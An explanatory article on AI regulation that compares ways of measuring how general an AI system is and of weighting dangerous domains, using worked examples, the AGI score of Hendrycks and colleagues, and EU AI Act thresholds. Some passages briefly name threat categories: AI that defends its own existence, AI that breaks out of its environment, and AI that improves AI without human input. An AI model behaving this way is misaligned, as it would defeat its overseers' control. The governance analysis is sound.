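# Weighting dangerous domains when measuring how general an AI system is

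## What it means to weight dangerous domains

Some laws, and many proposals for governing artificial intelligence (AI), treat a system differently once it is competent in many fields at once. Such a rule needs a breadth measure, which is a number or count of the domains in which a system is competent. A domain is a field that the measure counts as one item, such as biology, software or tax law. Skill at breaking into hospital networks is more worrying than skill at tax law, but a measure that counts all domains equally would give a low score to a system that is very good at the first and bad at nearly everything else. Designers can therefore make the usual candidates for special treatment (biology, cyber offence, persuasion and AI research) count for more than other domains, or give each of them a separate threshold.

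### Why a rule would depend on breadth

Narrow tools, such as programs that predict the shapes of proteins or transcribe speech, can provide much of what people want from AI. *A Case for Specialisation in Non-Human Entities* (2025) argues for specialised systems over general ones. A legislature that wanted to permit narrow tools while restricting general systems would need a test that separates the two. The European Union's AI Act has a rough one, since it defines a general-purpose model partly by its "significant generality" (quoted in Wang, Selbst and colleagues, *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, 2026). *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that most definitions describe what a model produces and leave out how general it is. Singapore's framework, for instance, covers a small tool that generates text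 or images but not a highly general model that generates no content.

Generality is hard to measure. In discussions of the AI Act, people often judge a system's generality by how diverse its use cases are. *A Case for Specialisation in Non-Human Entities* points out that it can be unclear what a use case is. A language model that translates messages on a social media platform looks very general if its use is described as "social media", but narrow if its use is described as "predicting the next token" (the next fragment of text). The paper instead defines a system as general if outside users can ask it to perform a large number of tasks. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), propose a scale of five levels, the top three being mastery of several task domains, of most human cognitive domains, and of all of them. *Defining AI Agents* (2026)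 contrasts this scale with an earlier scheme by Morris and colleagues, who grade systems by the minimum performance they reach across tasks and recognise only two degrees of breadth, narrow and general. Both approaches depend on a chosen list of domains, and neither gives a domain more weight for being dangerous.

Regulators could avoid measuring generality by limiting training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes banning training runs above 10^24 FLOP and requiring approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. Inspectors can check compute by tracking chips, which they can't do for generality. However, a compute limit doesn't show what a model is good at, and, as the proposal acknowledges, the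 same compute produces more capable models each year as algorithms improve.

Wang and colleagues doubt that it makes sense to regulate generality. One model can screen job applicants, write children's stories and draft legal documents, and each use brings its own risks. These uses mostly share technical features, such as the model's size and training compute, which are poor predictors of harm. They want regulators to focus on uses and effects instead. That advice suits hiring and lending, where an official can inspect the use, but it works less well when the harm comes from a user who hides what he is doing, because the system's competence is then almost the only thing anyone can examine beforehand.

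The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) observes that narrow systems can also pose significant risks. A rule based on breadth alone would not cover a narrow but dangerous system, which is a reason to weight dangerous domains.

### The weighted score

Suppose a measure covers n domains, and tests give a system a score x between 0 and 1 in each. The risk weight w of a domain is a multiplier that makes the domain count for more because competence in it could do more harm. The weighted score S is the sum of the domain scores, each multiplied by its weight, divided by the sum of the weights:

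S = (w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

Statisticians have long used this formula, a weighted arithmetic average. Saltelli, Saisana and Paruolo (2011), in *Weights as Importance in Composite Indicators*, call it by far the most common way to build a composite indicator, an index that merges several measurements into one number. A regulator turns the score into a rule by adding a cut-off, the value of S at which the rule begins to apply.

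S depends only on the ratios between the weights, so doubling every weight doesn't change it, and increasing one domain's weight reduces the relative weight of all the others. Since S is an average, a high score in one domain makes up for a low score in another, a property known as compensation. This is awkward in a measure of danger, because a system's ignorance of tax law lowers S without making the system any less able to attack a network.

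Someone also has to choose the weights. *EmbodiedGovBench* (2026), a benchmark for the governance of embodied agents such as robots, treats equal weights as a neutral default, and recommends recomputing the rankings under at least three sets of weights and reporting any reversals. Recomputing is good practice, but equal weights are less clearly neutral, because using them is a judgement that a point gained in biology matters as much as one gained in tax law.

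Expected harm would be a better foundation. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, point out that limits on quite different dangers can use the same unit, such as expected deaths or dollars of damage. The weights could be derived from expected harm if anyone could say how much of it each further point of competence adds. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, attempted a related calculation to compare different companies' thresholds. For each way of doing harm, they multiply the yearly number of attacks by the chance that an attack succeeds and by the damage per success, then subtract the harm that would have occurred without AI. They calculate figures for cyber offence, though they label their parameter values as illustrative. For biology, they judged the evidence too thin to support a number. AI research leads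 to no single kind of harm, so they looked at the rate of AI progress instead. A full set of risk weights would need all these domains in one unit, which nobody has yet, so for now the weights are largely a matter of opinion.

### Three designs

A rule that uses a weighted score has a single cut-off for the whole average. Separate triggers are cut-offs for individual domains, and each applies regardless of how the system scores in the others. The safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind follow this second pattern. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), each company defines capability thresholds that trigger stronger security and deployment controls.

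A two-stage rule first screens for general capability and then tests for named dangers in the systems that pass. The screen can use something other than a measure of breadth, such as training compute. Koessler and colleagues recommend compute as the initial filter, with capability thresholds as the main trigger for safeguards. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) likewise describes compute as most useful for identifying models that need further evaluation.

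### A worked example

Suppose an evaluation covers ten domains, one of them cyber offence, and uses a cut-off of 0.5. System A, a generalist, scores 0.6 in every domain. System B, a cyber offence specialist, scores 0.95 in that domain and 0.2 in each of the other nine.

A's weighted score is 0.6 whatever the weights, because A scores 0.6 in every domain. With equal weights, B's score is (0.95 + 9 × 0.2) / 10, or 0.275, far below the cut-off of 0.5. If cyber offence has a weight of w and the other nine domains each have a weight of 1, B's score is (0.95w + 1.8) / (w + 9), which reaches 0.5 only when w is 6. Cyber offence then has 6 of the 15 units of weight, or 40% of the total, even though the measure is meant to capture breadth.

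A cyber weight heavy enough to bring the specialist, System A, under the rule can also exclude a generalist that is bad at hacking. System C, for example, scores 0.7 in nine domains and 0.1 in cyber offence. It is broader than A by any ordinary measure, and with equal weights it scores 0.64. With a cyber weight of 6, its score falls to 0.46 and the rule no longer covers it.

If designers also give biology, persuasion and AI research a weight of 6, B drops back to 0.35. Raising the weight of all four dangerous domains equally cannot bring B up to the cut-off, because even if the six ordinary domains counted for nothing, B would score (0.95 + 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.2) / 4, or about 0.39. The list of dangerous domains could easily be longer than four. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study that gathered the judgements of 272 experts, has a category of dangerous capabilities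 that also includes deception, political strategy, situational awareness and self-proliferation. Each added domain would reduce the others' share of the total weight. A regulator could lower the cut-off to 0.35, but the rule would then cover every system that scores a mediocre 0.35 in every domain.

A separate trigger for cyber offence, set at 0.9, applies to B immediately. It does not apply to A, whose cyber score is only 0.6, so it does not help a regulator concerned with generality itself. A two-stage rule that screens for breadth first misses B, because B fails the screen and is never tested for cyber offence.

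| Design | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights, cut-off 0.5 | 0.60, covered | 0.275, not covered | 0.64, covered |
| Cyber weight 6, cut-off 0.5 | 0.60, covered | 0.50, covered | 0.46, not covered |
| Weight 6 on four dangerous domains, cut-off 0.5 | 0.60, covered | 0.35, not covered | 0.58, covered |
| Separate cyber trigger at 0.9 | not covered | covered | not covered |
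| Two stages: equal-weight breadth of 0.5, then cyber at 0.9 | passes the screen, no cyber finding | fails the screen | passes the screen, no cyber finding |

The example is contrived in that B's scores are far apart, while real systems that are excellent at one hard intellectual task are often good at others. How often is an empirical question. But a rule should still handle a specialized system, because a developer can build one on purpose.

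### What speaks for each design

A weighted score is attractive because it gives one decision. The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (OECD and European Commission, 2008) lists among the advantages of a single index that it can summarise a complicated reality and is easier to interpret than many separate indicators. A weighted score can also reflect combinations of skills. For example, a system that scores 0.85 in all four dangerous domains and 0.3 in the other six stays under every separate trigger set at 0.9, but its weighted score is 0.74 if each dangerous domain has a weight of 6 and each of the others has a weight of 1.

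Combinations of dangerous capabilities are a real concern. In the cyber model of Anterola and colleagues, an attacker can enter a network by phishing (tricking somebody into giving access) or by exploiting a software flaw. If each route works half the time and the two are independent, the attacker gets in 75% of the time, so a system that is both persuasive and technically skilled is more dangerous than either skill alone suggests. The later phases of an attack must all succeed, so their probabilities multiply. An average reflects neither pattern. It does rise when several dangerous scores are high together, which is somewhat useful, but it is a crude way to measure how capabilities combine.

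Separate triggers are easier to interpret than a weighted score. A score of 0.5 doesn't show whether the developer should restrict help with hacking, filter questions about pathogens or guard the model against theft. The European Commission and the OECD warn that a composite whose construction is not transparent may hide serious failings in single dimensions and make it harder to find the remedy. A trigger for one domain can be tied to a specific safeguard. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a definition by Anthropic under which reaching a capability threshold means both that the risk has risen and that the company needs to upgrade its safeguards. However, the same evaluation criticizes most of the Anthropic thresholds it examined for lacking numbers, so triggers are not always clear. Koessler and colleagues add that companies which set triggers one at a time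 may unintentionally place them at unequal levels of risk, and so spend too much effort on one danger and too little on another. Separate triggers therefore still involve some weighting, through the choice of where to set each cut-off.

The best argument for the two-stage rule is that it saves effort. Thorough tests for dangerous capabilities take time and specialists, so running them on every translation tool would be wasteful. Compute is particularly easy to use as a screen because a developer can forecast it before training begins. How well the rule works then depends on how many systems like B the screen misses, and a rule can catch those systems by adding a separate trigger that applies regardless of breadth.

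Three difficulties affect all of these designs to varying degrees. The first is double-counting, where one underlying skill raises the scores of several listed domains and so gains extra influence. *Ratings and rankings* (Paruolo, 2013) examined five composite indicators and found that in many cases a variable's declared importance was very different from its actual influence. The second is that a proxy, which stands in for something not measured directly, can mislead in either direction. A harmless-looking test may track dangerous competence, while a high score on a dangerous-looking one may overstate what an attacker could achieve in practice. The third is that threat assessments change after the weights are set. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) treats a capability's risk tier as dependent on context, and Anterola and colleagues record that Anthropic's policy of February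 2026 dropped a cyber category for which the company had never settled a threshold.

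## An equal-weight definition of AGI, and tiers for tool AI

A designer who worries that risk weights will become outdated can leave them out, as two well-known proposals do. One gives ten abilities equal weight in a score for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI with the full range of a person's mental abilities. The other sorts systems into tiers by how many of three broad properties they have. Neither gives extra weight to biology, cyber offence, persuasion or AI research.

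### Ten abilities at 10% each

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that equals or surpasses a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency", meaning breadth and depth. The paper turns this definition into a score from 0% to 100%, where 100% means AGI. Its lead author works at the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and the co-authors include computer scientists, an economist and a psychologist who studies intelligence.

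Hendrycks and colleagues took the ten abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, a map of human mental abilities that psychologists built through a century of factor analysis. In factor analysis, psychologists look for test scores that rise and fall together across many people. If people who do well on one vocabulary test also tend to do well on others, they infer a common ability behind the scores. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) describes the map as having three layers, with over 80 narrow abilities at the bottom, the broad abilities in the middle and general intelligence at the top. Kevin McGrew, the psychologist among the co-authors, had earlier listed sixteen broad abilities. They left out six physical or sensory ones, such as smell and touch, and derived their ten from the rest.

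Domain-specific knowledge is one of McGrew's sixteen abilities, but it has no item of its own among the paper's ten. This looks deliberate, because the paper aims to measure cognitive abilities, not specialised know-how of economic value. Virology and network intrusion are specialised know-how, so skill in them hardly affects the score.

Each ability is worth 10 points, and the points add up to the AGI score:

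| Ability | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | from spelling to long documents | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | from arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | new problems, planning, reading other minds | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | holding and changing information in attention | 2 | 4 |
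| Long-term memory storage | learning from recent experience | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | fluent recall without invented facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | understanding and making images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | speech, voice, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **AGI score** | | **27%** | **57%** |

The rule of equal weights covers the ten abilities but not their parts. Hendrycks and colleagues divide the 10 points evenly within general knowledge, mathematics and speed, and unevenly within the other seven abilities. Natural science gets 2 points for physics, chemistry and biology together, and the sample biology question asks which molecule is the final electron acceptor in cellular respiration. Planning and keeping a musical beat get 1 point each. Auditory processing counts five times as much as natural science. Those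 proportions may suit a description of the human mind, but they would be strange in a measure of danger. A regulator who wanted to give biology more weight would have only its share of the 2 points for natural science to work with, and would have to add a new domain.

### Reading the scores

*AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) attributes most of the gain between OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-5 to image and audio support, a larger context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) and better mathematics. Image and audio support alone accounted for 10 of the 30 extra points. Khoja is also a co-author of the AGI definition.

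Nobody seems to have published an official score for a newer model. In August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only these two. In *Do we already have AGI?*, the commentator Todd guesses that GPT-5.4 would score higher than GPT-5 but below 100%. In 2025 Khoja gave a 50% chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. In a later note to his article with Hiscott, he wrote that newer models had made him more confident in that forecast.

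The breakdown of GPT-5's score shows that double-counting can also happen outside dangerous domains. GPT-5 loses 6 points in visual processing, 3 of the 4 points for visual working memory, and 2 of the 4 for induction, the part of reasoning that involves finding the rule behind a pattern. Khoja and Hiscott suspect that poor vision explains most of the trouble with induction, because top models score 15 to 40 points higher on a visual IQ test when the same problems are given as text. If they are right, GPT-5 loses up to 11 points because of weak vision, more than the 10 that visual processing is supposed to be worth, not counting the speed tests that use images. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that the ten abilities depend on one another. Vision therefore has more influence on the score than its declared weight suggests. Paruolo found the same gap between declared and actual importance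 in older indices.

### Dangerous systems under their own names

Near the end of the paper, Hendrycks and colleagues list seven types of strategically important AI, some of which, they write, "can arrive before or after AGI". AGI is one of the seven. Three others correspond to domains that a designer might want to weight:

- Pandemic AI can "engineer and produce new, infectious, and virulent pathogens" that could cause a pandemic.
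- Cyberwarfare AI can design and carry out sophisticated cyber campaigns in several stages against critical infrastructure, such as energy grids and financial systems.
- Recursive AI can conduct the whole process of AI research and development by itself, and so create markedly more advanced systems without human input.

The remaining types are Self-Sustaining AI, superintelligence and Replacement AI. Self-Sustaining AI can run indefinitely, acquire resources and defend its existence, while Replacement AI would make human labour obsolete. Persuasion has no type of its own. The closest ability in the score is theory of mind, the ability to work out what somebody else believes, which gets 2 points.

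These definitions set a high bar. Read literally, "engineer and produce" describes a system that makes the pathogen itself. A chatbot that guides a novice through the laboratory work might not qualify, though many biosecurity proposals are concerned with this kind of uplift (how much an AI improves a person's success at a task). A system that does nine tenths of AI research and leaves the rest to people isn't Recursive AI either. The paper gives no cut-offs for any of these definitions. It cites two question-and-answer benchmarks for Pandemic AI but doesn't give a pass mark.

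The AGI score measures breadth, while the named types describe dangers. A system can be Cyberwarfare AI with a score of 40%, and reaching 100% would not make it Pandemic AI. The paper in effect sketches separate triggers and leaves others to set the values. The Center for AI Safety's public dashboard similarly tracks progress towards AGI separately from a Risk Index, according to its *AI Safety Newsletter #66*. This division is sound as measurement, but it could cause problems in legislation, where a drafter might adopt the score because it is a number and leave out the list of types.

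### Aguirre's three properties

*Keep The Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) focuses more on which AI systems people should refuse to build than on how to measure them. Anthony Aguirre works at the Future of Life Institute, the AI-risk non-profit that published the essay. He objects to "human-level AI" because it doesn't specify which humans or which capabilities, and instead describes AGI as the combination of high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. TWiT's *Beyond Tool AI*, a write-up of an interview with him, defines autonomy as the ability to pursue goals independently, generality as the ability to perform across many domains, and intelligence as capability that matches or exceeds human performance. Aguirre said in the interview that most current systems are tools that "sit there until you ask them to do something".

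Aguirre's tiers depend on how many of the three properties are strong. A system weak in all three is in the lowest tier, and the tier rises with each strong property until all three are strong and the system is AGI. He wants to close what he calls the gates at that point. Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future* recommends building many other forms of AI, provided they remain human tools.

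The tiers also weight each property equally, but coarsely, because each property adds one step. They share a weakness with the average, which is that one strong property can make up for the lack of another. A clumsy but independent agent therefore lands in the same tier as an expert program that does nothing until somebody runs it.

A narrow biology model might design viral proteins better than any virologist but have no goals and no other skills. Only its intelligence is strong, so the count places it one step above the bottom, along with a chess program. Keep The Future Human acknowledges that such tools can do a great deal of damage, and compares them with a chainsaw. But because the count ranks the biology model and the chess program the same, any special precautions must come from a rule about what the tool does. That is defensible if the main worry is losing control of a machine, since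 a protein model won't resist being switched off, but it gives little protection against a person who uses the model to make a virus.

### The prohibitions in *A Narrow Path*

*A Narrow Path*, which the campaign group ControlAI published in 2024, responds to a similar fear with a different design. Its first phase aims to prevent anyone from developing superintelligence for 20 years. Later phases would build international oversight and then a science of AI that people can control. A critic of the plan, starship006 (2024), lists four conditions its policies aim to meet: no AIs that improve AIs, no AIs capable of breaking out of their environment, no unbounded AIs (roughly, systems whose limits nobody can state in advance), and a limit on general intelligence, so that no system becomes superhuman at general tasks.

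Only the limit on general intelligence depends on breadth. The ban on AIs that improve AIs acts as a separate trigger for AI research, and it would apply even to a program that could do nothing else. The ban on breaking out overlaps with cyber offence, because a system must usually defeat some computer security to escape its environment. A specialist hacking tool could therefore be banned under *A Narrow Path* but rank low in Aguirre's tiers. Neither would catch the virus designer unless it counted as unbounded. *A Narrow Path* has no specific condition for biology or persuasion because it deals with extinction through AI that nobody controls, and misuse by people is mostly a separate problem.

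starship006 thinks the conditions are fairly costly and that the measures needed to meet them would be unpopular. The cost depends a lot on how widely one reads them. Programmers already use AI to write the software for new AI, so a strict reading of the first condition would forbid ordinary work. A count of broad properties avoids that argument by not mentioning AI research at all.

### The case for equal weights

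Weighting domains by risk requires estimates of harm in a common unit, which nobody has yet. An AGI score with equal weights does not depend on a forecast of threats, so it would not need revising if attackers turned out to care more about chemistry than biology.

Defenders can also argue that equal weights are harder to politicise. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares rival definitions of AGI, rates this one highly on breadth because psychological theory fixed the ten domains beforehand. Nobody can narrow the list after seeing a system's results without openly revising the definition, so a developer can't pass by excelling at a few convenient domains. But the paper separates the origin of CHC theory from choices people later made for AI, including how to adapt and weight the tests. CHC theory supports the list of abilities, but it doesn't imply that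 each should count for 10%.

Attaching legal duties to a score would also put pressure on the grading. Hendrycks and colleagues describe tasks instead of fixing a set of questions, and they expect different people to issue their own estimates of a model's score. That keeps the definition usable as old tests stop being useful, and it's harmless in a research paper. But if a law's duties began at, say, 80%, a company whose model scored 81% would have good reason to dispute how someone had graded the model's rhythm test.

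Equal weighting is itself a choice of weights, and other people have made different ones from the same theory. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) draws on CHC theory too, but its generality score is

G = 0.5 × (average of the cognitive domains) + 0.5 × (sensorimotor score)

with every domain scored 0, 0.5 or 1. A language model without senses or a body can't get above 0.5, however well it reasons. Hendrycks and colleagues concede the general point. They call their weights "one of many possible configurations", chosen to give priority to breadth, and accept that other schemes could be reasonable.

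They have a better reply than that concession: the exact weights may not matter much. Their ten abilities have 47 scored parts. If every part counts equally, speed, with ten parts, makes up 21% of the total, and memory retrieval, with two, makes up 4%. GPT-4 still scores 27%, and GPT-5 scores 54% instead of 57%. Two models are a small sample, but a fairly drastic change of weights within the list changes their scores very little. Which abilities are on the list matters more, as the sensorimotor half of the rival score shows.

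### Critics who want a lower score

Most published criticism of the equal weights is unrelated to danger. In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) imagines a system that scores 90% on speed and 0% on memory storage. Its speed earns 9 points towards AGI, yet he doubts that anything unable to retain new information is generally intelligent. Hendrycks and colleagues similarly warn about a system that scores 90% overall but has no memory storage, and they recommend publishing the full profile of domain scores alongside the total.

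*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) tries to repair this with generalised means. For n scores x and a chosen exponent p, the generalised mean is

M = ((x₁^p + x₂^p + … + xₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

With p = 1, the generalized mean is the ordinary average. As p falls, low scores reduce the result more. GPT-5 scores 57% at p = 1 and about 49% at p = 0.5, and its result falls to zero as p approaches 0 because of its one zero, for memory storage. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* combines the results over a range of exponents, which gives GPT-5 a score of about 24%.

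This is better for measuring general intelligence but worse for catching dangerous specialists. System B from the worked example scores 0.95 in cyber offence and 0.2 in nine other domains. Its ordinary average is 0.275, but its overall score falls to about 0.23 as p approaches 0, because its weakness in the other nine domains counts more.

Raising p does the opposite, because high scores then dominate. With p = 10, System B scores about 0.75 and exceeds the cut-off of 0.5 without any risk weights. But a system that scored 0.95 in tax law and 0.2 elsewhere would get the same score. With equal weights, raising p makes the measure sensitive to specialists in every domain, so a regulator who wants to exempt the tax program has to specify which domains are dangerous.

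### Dangerous well below 100%

The most important objection for regulation is that a system can do serious harm without being close to AGI. A model with no sight, hearing or memory from one day to the next would still get 50 points if it had full marks in knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning and retrieval. Text-based working memory would add 2 points, and fast reading, writing and arithmetic would add 3, for a total of 55%, slightly below GPT-5. None of the model's gaps would stop it from writing malicious code. A mediocre programmer could get the same score, because none of the ten abilities includes a test of hacking.

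OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is the nearest real case. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports that OpenAI considers it the first model to cross the company's Critical threshold for cyber capability, and that in testing it found and used two previously unknown flaws in the engine of Google's browser. Whether Astra is AGI is disputed. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people may look back on it as the arrival of AGI, but the company made no formal claim. Astra has no published AGI score, so how far it falls below 100% is a guess. Khoja's forecast suggests that it probably does fall short, since it gave even odds of a 95% model only by the end of 2028.

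Astra is weaker evidence against breadth measures in general. It can also research topics, edit spreadsheets and build websites, largely on its own once it has a goal, so Aguirre's tiers would place it high without any test of hacking. A score with a cut-off well below 100% might also cover it, but that cut-off is hard to set. GPT-5 already scored 57% in 2025, so a cut-off of 50% would cover ordinary office assistants, while one of 80% would miss the blind and deaf model with full marks in reasoning.

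Defenders of equal weights can answer that a breadth score shouldn't be used to detect danger, and that Hendrycks and colleagues defined Pandemic AI and Cyberwarfare AI separately for this reason. Adding risk weights, on this view, would make the score a worse measure of breadth without making it a reliable measure of danger. This seems right about measurement, but it means the defenders also need separate triggers for danger, with tests and cut-offs that apply at any AGI score. *A Definition of AGI* supplies neither the tests nor the cut-offs.

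## The EU AI Act: one capability score or a second trigger

Hendrycks and colleagues' definition has no legal force, so they could leave the tests and cut-offs for dangerous systems to others. The European Union's AI Act is law, and it regulates general-purpose models using two conditions. The first is that a model is general, and the second is that it is among the most capable models or has a comparable impact. The developer of a model that meets both must assess and reduce what the Act calls systemic risks, including help with building weapons. How officials should measure either condition is still largely open, and three expert studies from 2025 reach different conclusions.

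### How the Act classifies models

Article 3(63), reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 3*, defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", and can be built into a variety of applications by other developers. The Act doesn't define significant generality. As a rough guide, Recital 98, one of the explanatory passages that precede the articles, treats a model as general if it has at least a billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and was trained on a large amount of data by self-supervision, which means learning to predict hidden parts of the data.

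In July 2025 the Commission published guidelines with a narrower test. Under these, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) quotes the reason that no other kind of output "confers such a wide range of capabilities". The guidelines exclude models trained to play chess or to simulate the weather. They aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

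The other test is in *Article 51*. A general-purpose model has systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, or if the European Commission decides that it has equivalent capabilities or impact. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The law presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, a hundred times the figure in the guidelines.

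A developer whose model reaches the threshold of 10^25 FLOP must notify the Commission within two weeks, and the European Commission's *Article 52* allows it to argue against the classification in the same notification. The argument has to rest on the model's capabilities, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). A small but dangerous model has an advantage because a model below the threshold isn't classified unless somebody shows that it should be, by testing it or through a decision of the Commission.

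High-impact capabilities are also a relative standard. As the best models improve, an unchanged model can fall out of the most advanced group, even though anyone who misuses it can still do as much damage as before. A relative standard makes sense for monitoring the most advanced models, whose capabilities nobody yet knows, but it makes less sense for a known danger, such as a model that reliably helps people make a pathogen.

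Recital 110 of the Act mentions chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks and lower barriers to weapons development. But the Act defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, so these dangers matter only for models that are already general. No article assigns a weight to biology or cyber offence.

### Biological sequences in Annex XIII

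When the Commission considers designating a model below the compute threshold, it must take account of the criteria reproduced in Prighter's *Annex XIII*. The list begins with the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the compute, and the kinds of input and output. The entry on inputs and outputs gives biological sequences as an example, but the Annex has no comparable phrase for cyber offence, persuasion or AI research.

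Qureshi and colleagues take this as a sign that the legislators had biological risks in mind. That's plausible, especially given Recital 110, but the example appears in an entry about types of data and includes no number, so it doesn't establish how heavily the Commission should weigh a biology model's sequences against its modest size. The Commission may cite the example as a reason for a decision, but that is much weaker than a risk weight or a separate trigger.

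Their test case is ESM3, a family of models that design proteins. A user supplies part of a protein's sequence, its structure or some keywords for its function, and the model fills in the rest. The smallest version, with 1.4 billion parameters, is free to download. Qureshi and colleagues divide a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent, and judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier. They based these judgements on the model's documentation and did not test them in a laboratory. Other researchers they cite doubt that today's biological tools add much to the real risk.

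Even if ESM3 were clearly dangerous, the Act might not cover it. ESM3 performs many tasks within protein biology, and its 1.4 billion parameters satisfy the rough guide in Recital 98. But it doesn't generate human language, so it fails the usual test in the guidelines. Article 51 applies only to general-purpose models, so the Commission can't use Annex XIII's mention of biological sequences against a protein model until it accepts that the model is general-purpose.

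The free version may also fall below the guidelines' compute threshold of 10^23 FLOP. Qureshi and colleagues give its training compute as 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP, ten times that threshold, but this looks like a mistake. A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens (the small pieces into which developers cut data). With 1.4 billion parameters and the 771 billion tokens that the paper reports, that gives about 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP, well below the threshold. The published figure fits the largest version, which has 98 billion parameters, much better. Either way, no version comes near 10^25 FLOP.

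Qureshi and colleagues suggest that the Commission could read "significant generality" broadly and designate ESM3 directly, or revise the guidelines so that a wide range of tasks within one specialised field is enough. Both options would loosen the breadth requirement without removing it, and a broad reading could also bring in harmless specialised models, since a weather model performs many tasks within its field too. Qureshi and colleagues also suggest amending Article 51 so that a model can have systemic risk without being general-purpose, which would create a separate trigger. They call this option robust but slow, because it needs new legislation.

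### Four cognitive domains

In October 2025, the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, published a collection of six studies by outside experts on how to apply these rules. It expected the studies to inform policy, but they carry a notice that they are not positions of the Commission. One study deals with the generality gate, and two others deal with the gate for systemic risk.

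Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*, try to turn "significant generality" into a measurement. Like Hendrycks and colleagues they start from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, but they end up with a much shorter list. From 14 abilities relevant to AI they choose four domains:

- attention and search, which is finding the relevant items in a stream of information
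- comprehension and expression
- conceptualisation, learning and abstraction
- quantitative and logical reasoning.

They accept that a different selection may be defensible. The list consists of four ways of thinking rather than fields of knowledge, so it doesn't include biology or hacking.

Burden and colleagues score models on more than 16,000 test questions. A language model rates how much of each ability a question demands. For each ability, they then select the questions where no other ability is in higher demand. The model's score for that ability is the level at which it answers half of these questions correctly. This filter is a sensible precaution against double-counting, because it makes a failure in reading less likely to look like a failure in logic. They also want to calibrate the levels against people, so that about one person in 1,000 could solve a question at level 3. They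 admit that this would be impractical for the hardest questions, because confirming a level of 5 could take some 100,000 participants.

They then compare three ways of combining the domain scores. One is the arithmetic mean, the ordinary average. For n scores x, the other two are:

Geometric mean = (x₁ × x₂ × … × xₙ)^(1/n)

Harmonic mean = n / (1/x₁ + 1/x₂ + … + 1/xₙ)

The means differ in how much they let high scores offset low ones. Suppose a model scores 6 in three domains and 2 in the fourth. Its arithmetic mean is 5, its geometric mean about 4.6 and its harmonic mean 4. The geometric and harmonic means penalise low scores, as the lower exponents do in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*.

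For the 15 language models in the study, the type of mean hardly matters. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, has means of 3.90, 3.87 and 3.84, and OpenAI's o1, the best of the group, has 5.33, 5.26 and 5.19. Based on the published means, the same models pass whichever mean the regulator uses, at every cut-off from 1 to 5 in steps of 0.25. Moving the cut-off changes much more, with eight models passing at 3.5, four at 4.0 and only o1 at 4.5. Burden and colleagues conclude that the cut-off affects the classification more than the type of mean does.

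This result holds because the tested models are evenly skilled, with no specialists among them. It might not hold for a lopsided model, as the example with a score of 2 shows. In any case, a stricter mean would only push System B, the cyber specialist from the worked example, further below the cut-off.

Burden and colleagues leave the cut-off to the authorities, though they favour something like 4.0 as an illustration. They write that this value captures models which people intuitively consider general-purpose, such as GPT-4o. But their own table gives GPT-4o a score of 3.90, so under a cut-off of 4.0 it would not legally count as general-purpose.

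Instead of using a mean, a regulator could set a pass mark in each domain and count the passes. Burden and colleagues mention requiring at least two passes, or three out of four. They found that requiring a pass in every domain quickly excluded models as the mark rose, and that one domain more or fewer could change the status of several models near the threshold. A count allows less compensation than an average because a very high score in one domain is still only one pass. The list of domains still affects the outcome. Two of the four domains have two parts each, and the experiment counted six abilities, so language and reasoning each counted twice while attention counted once.

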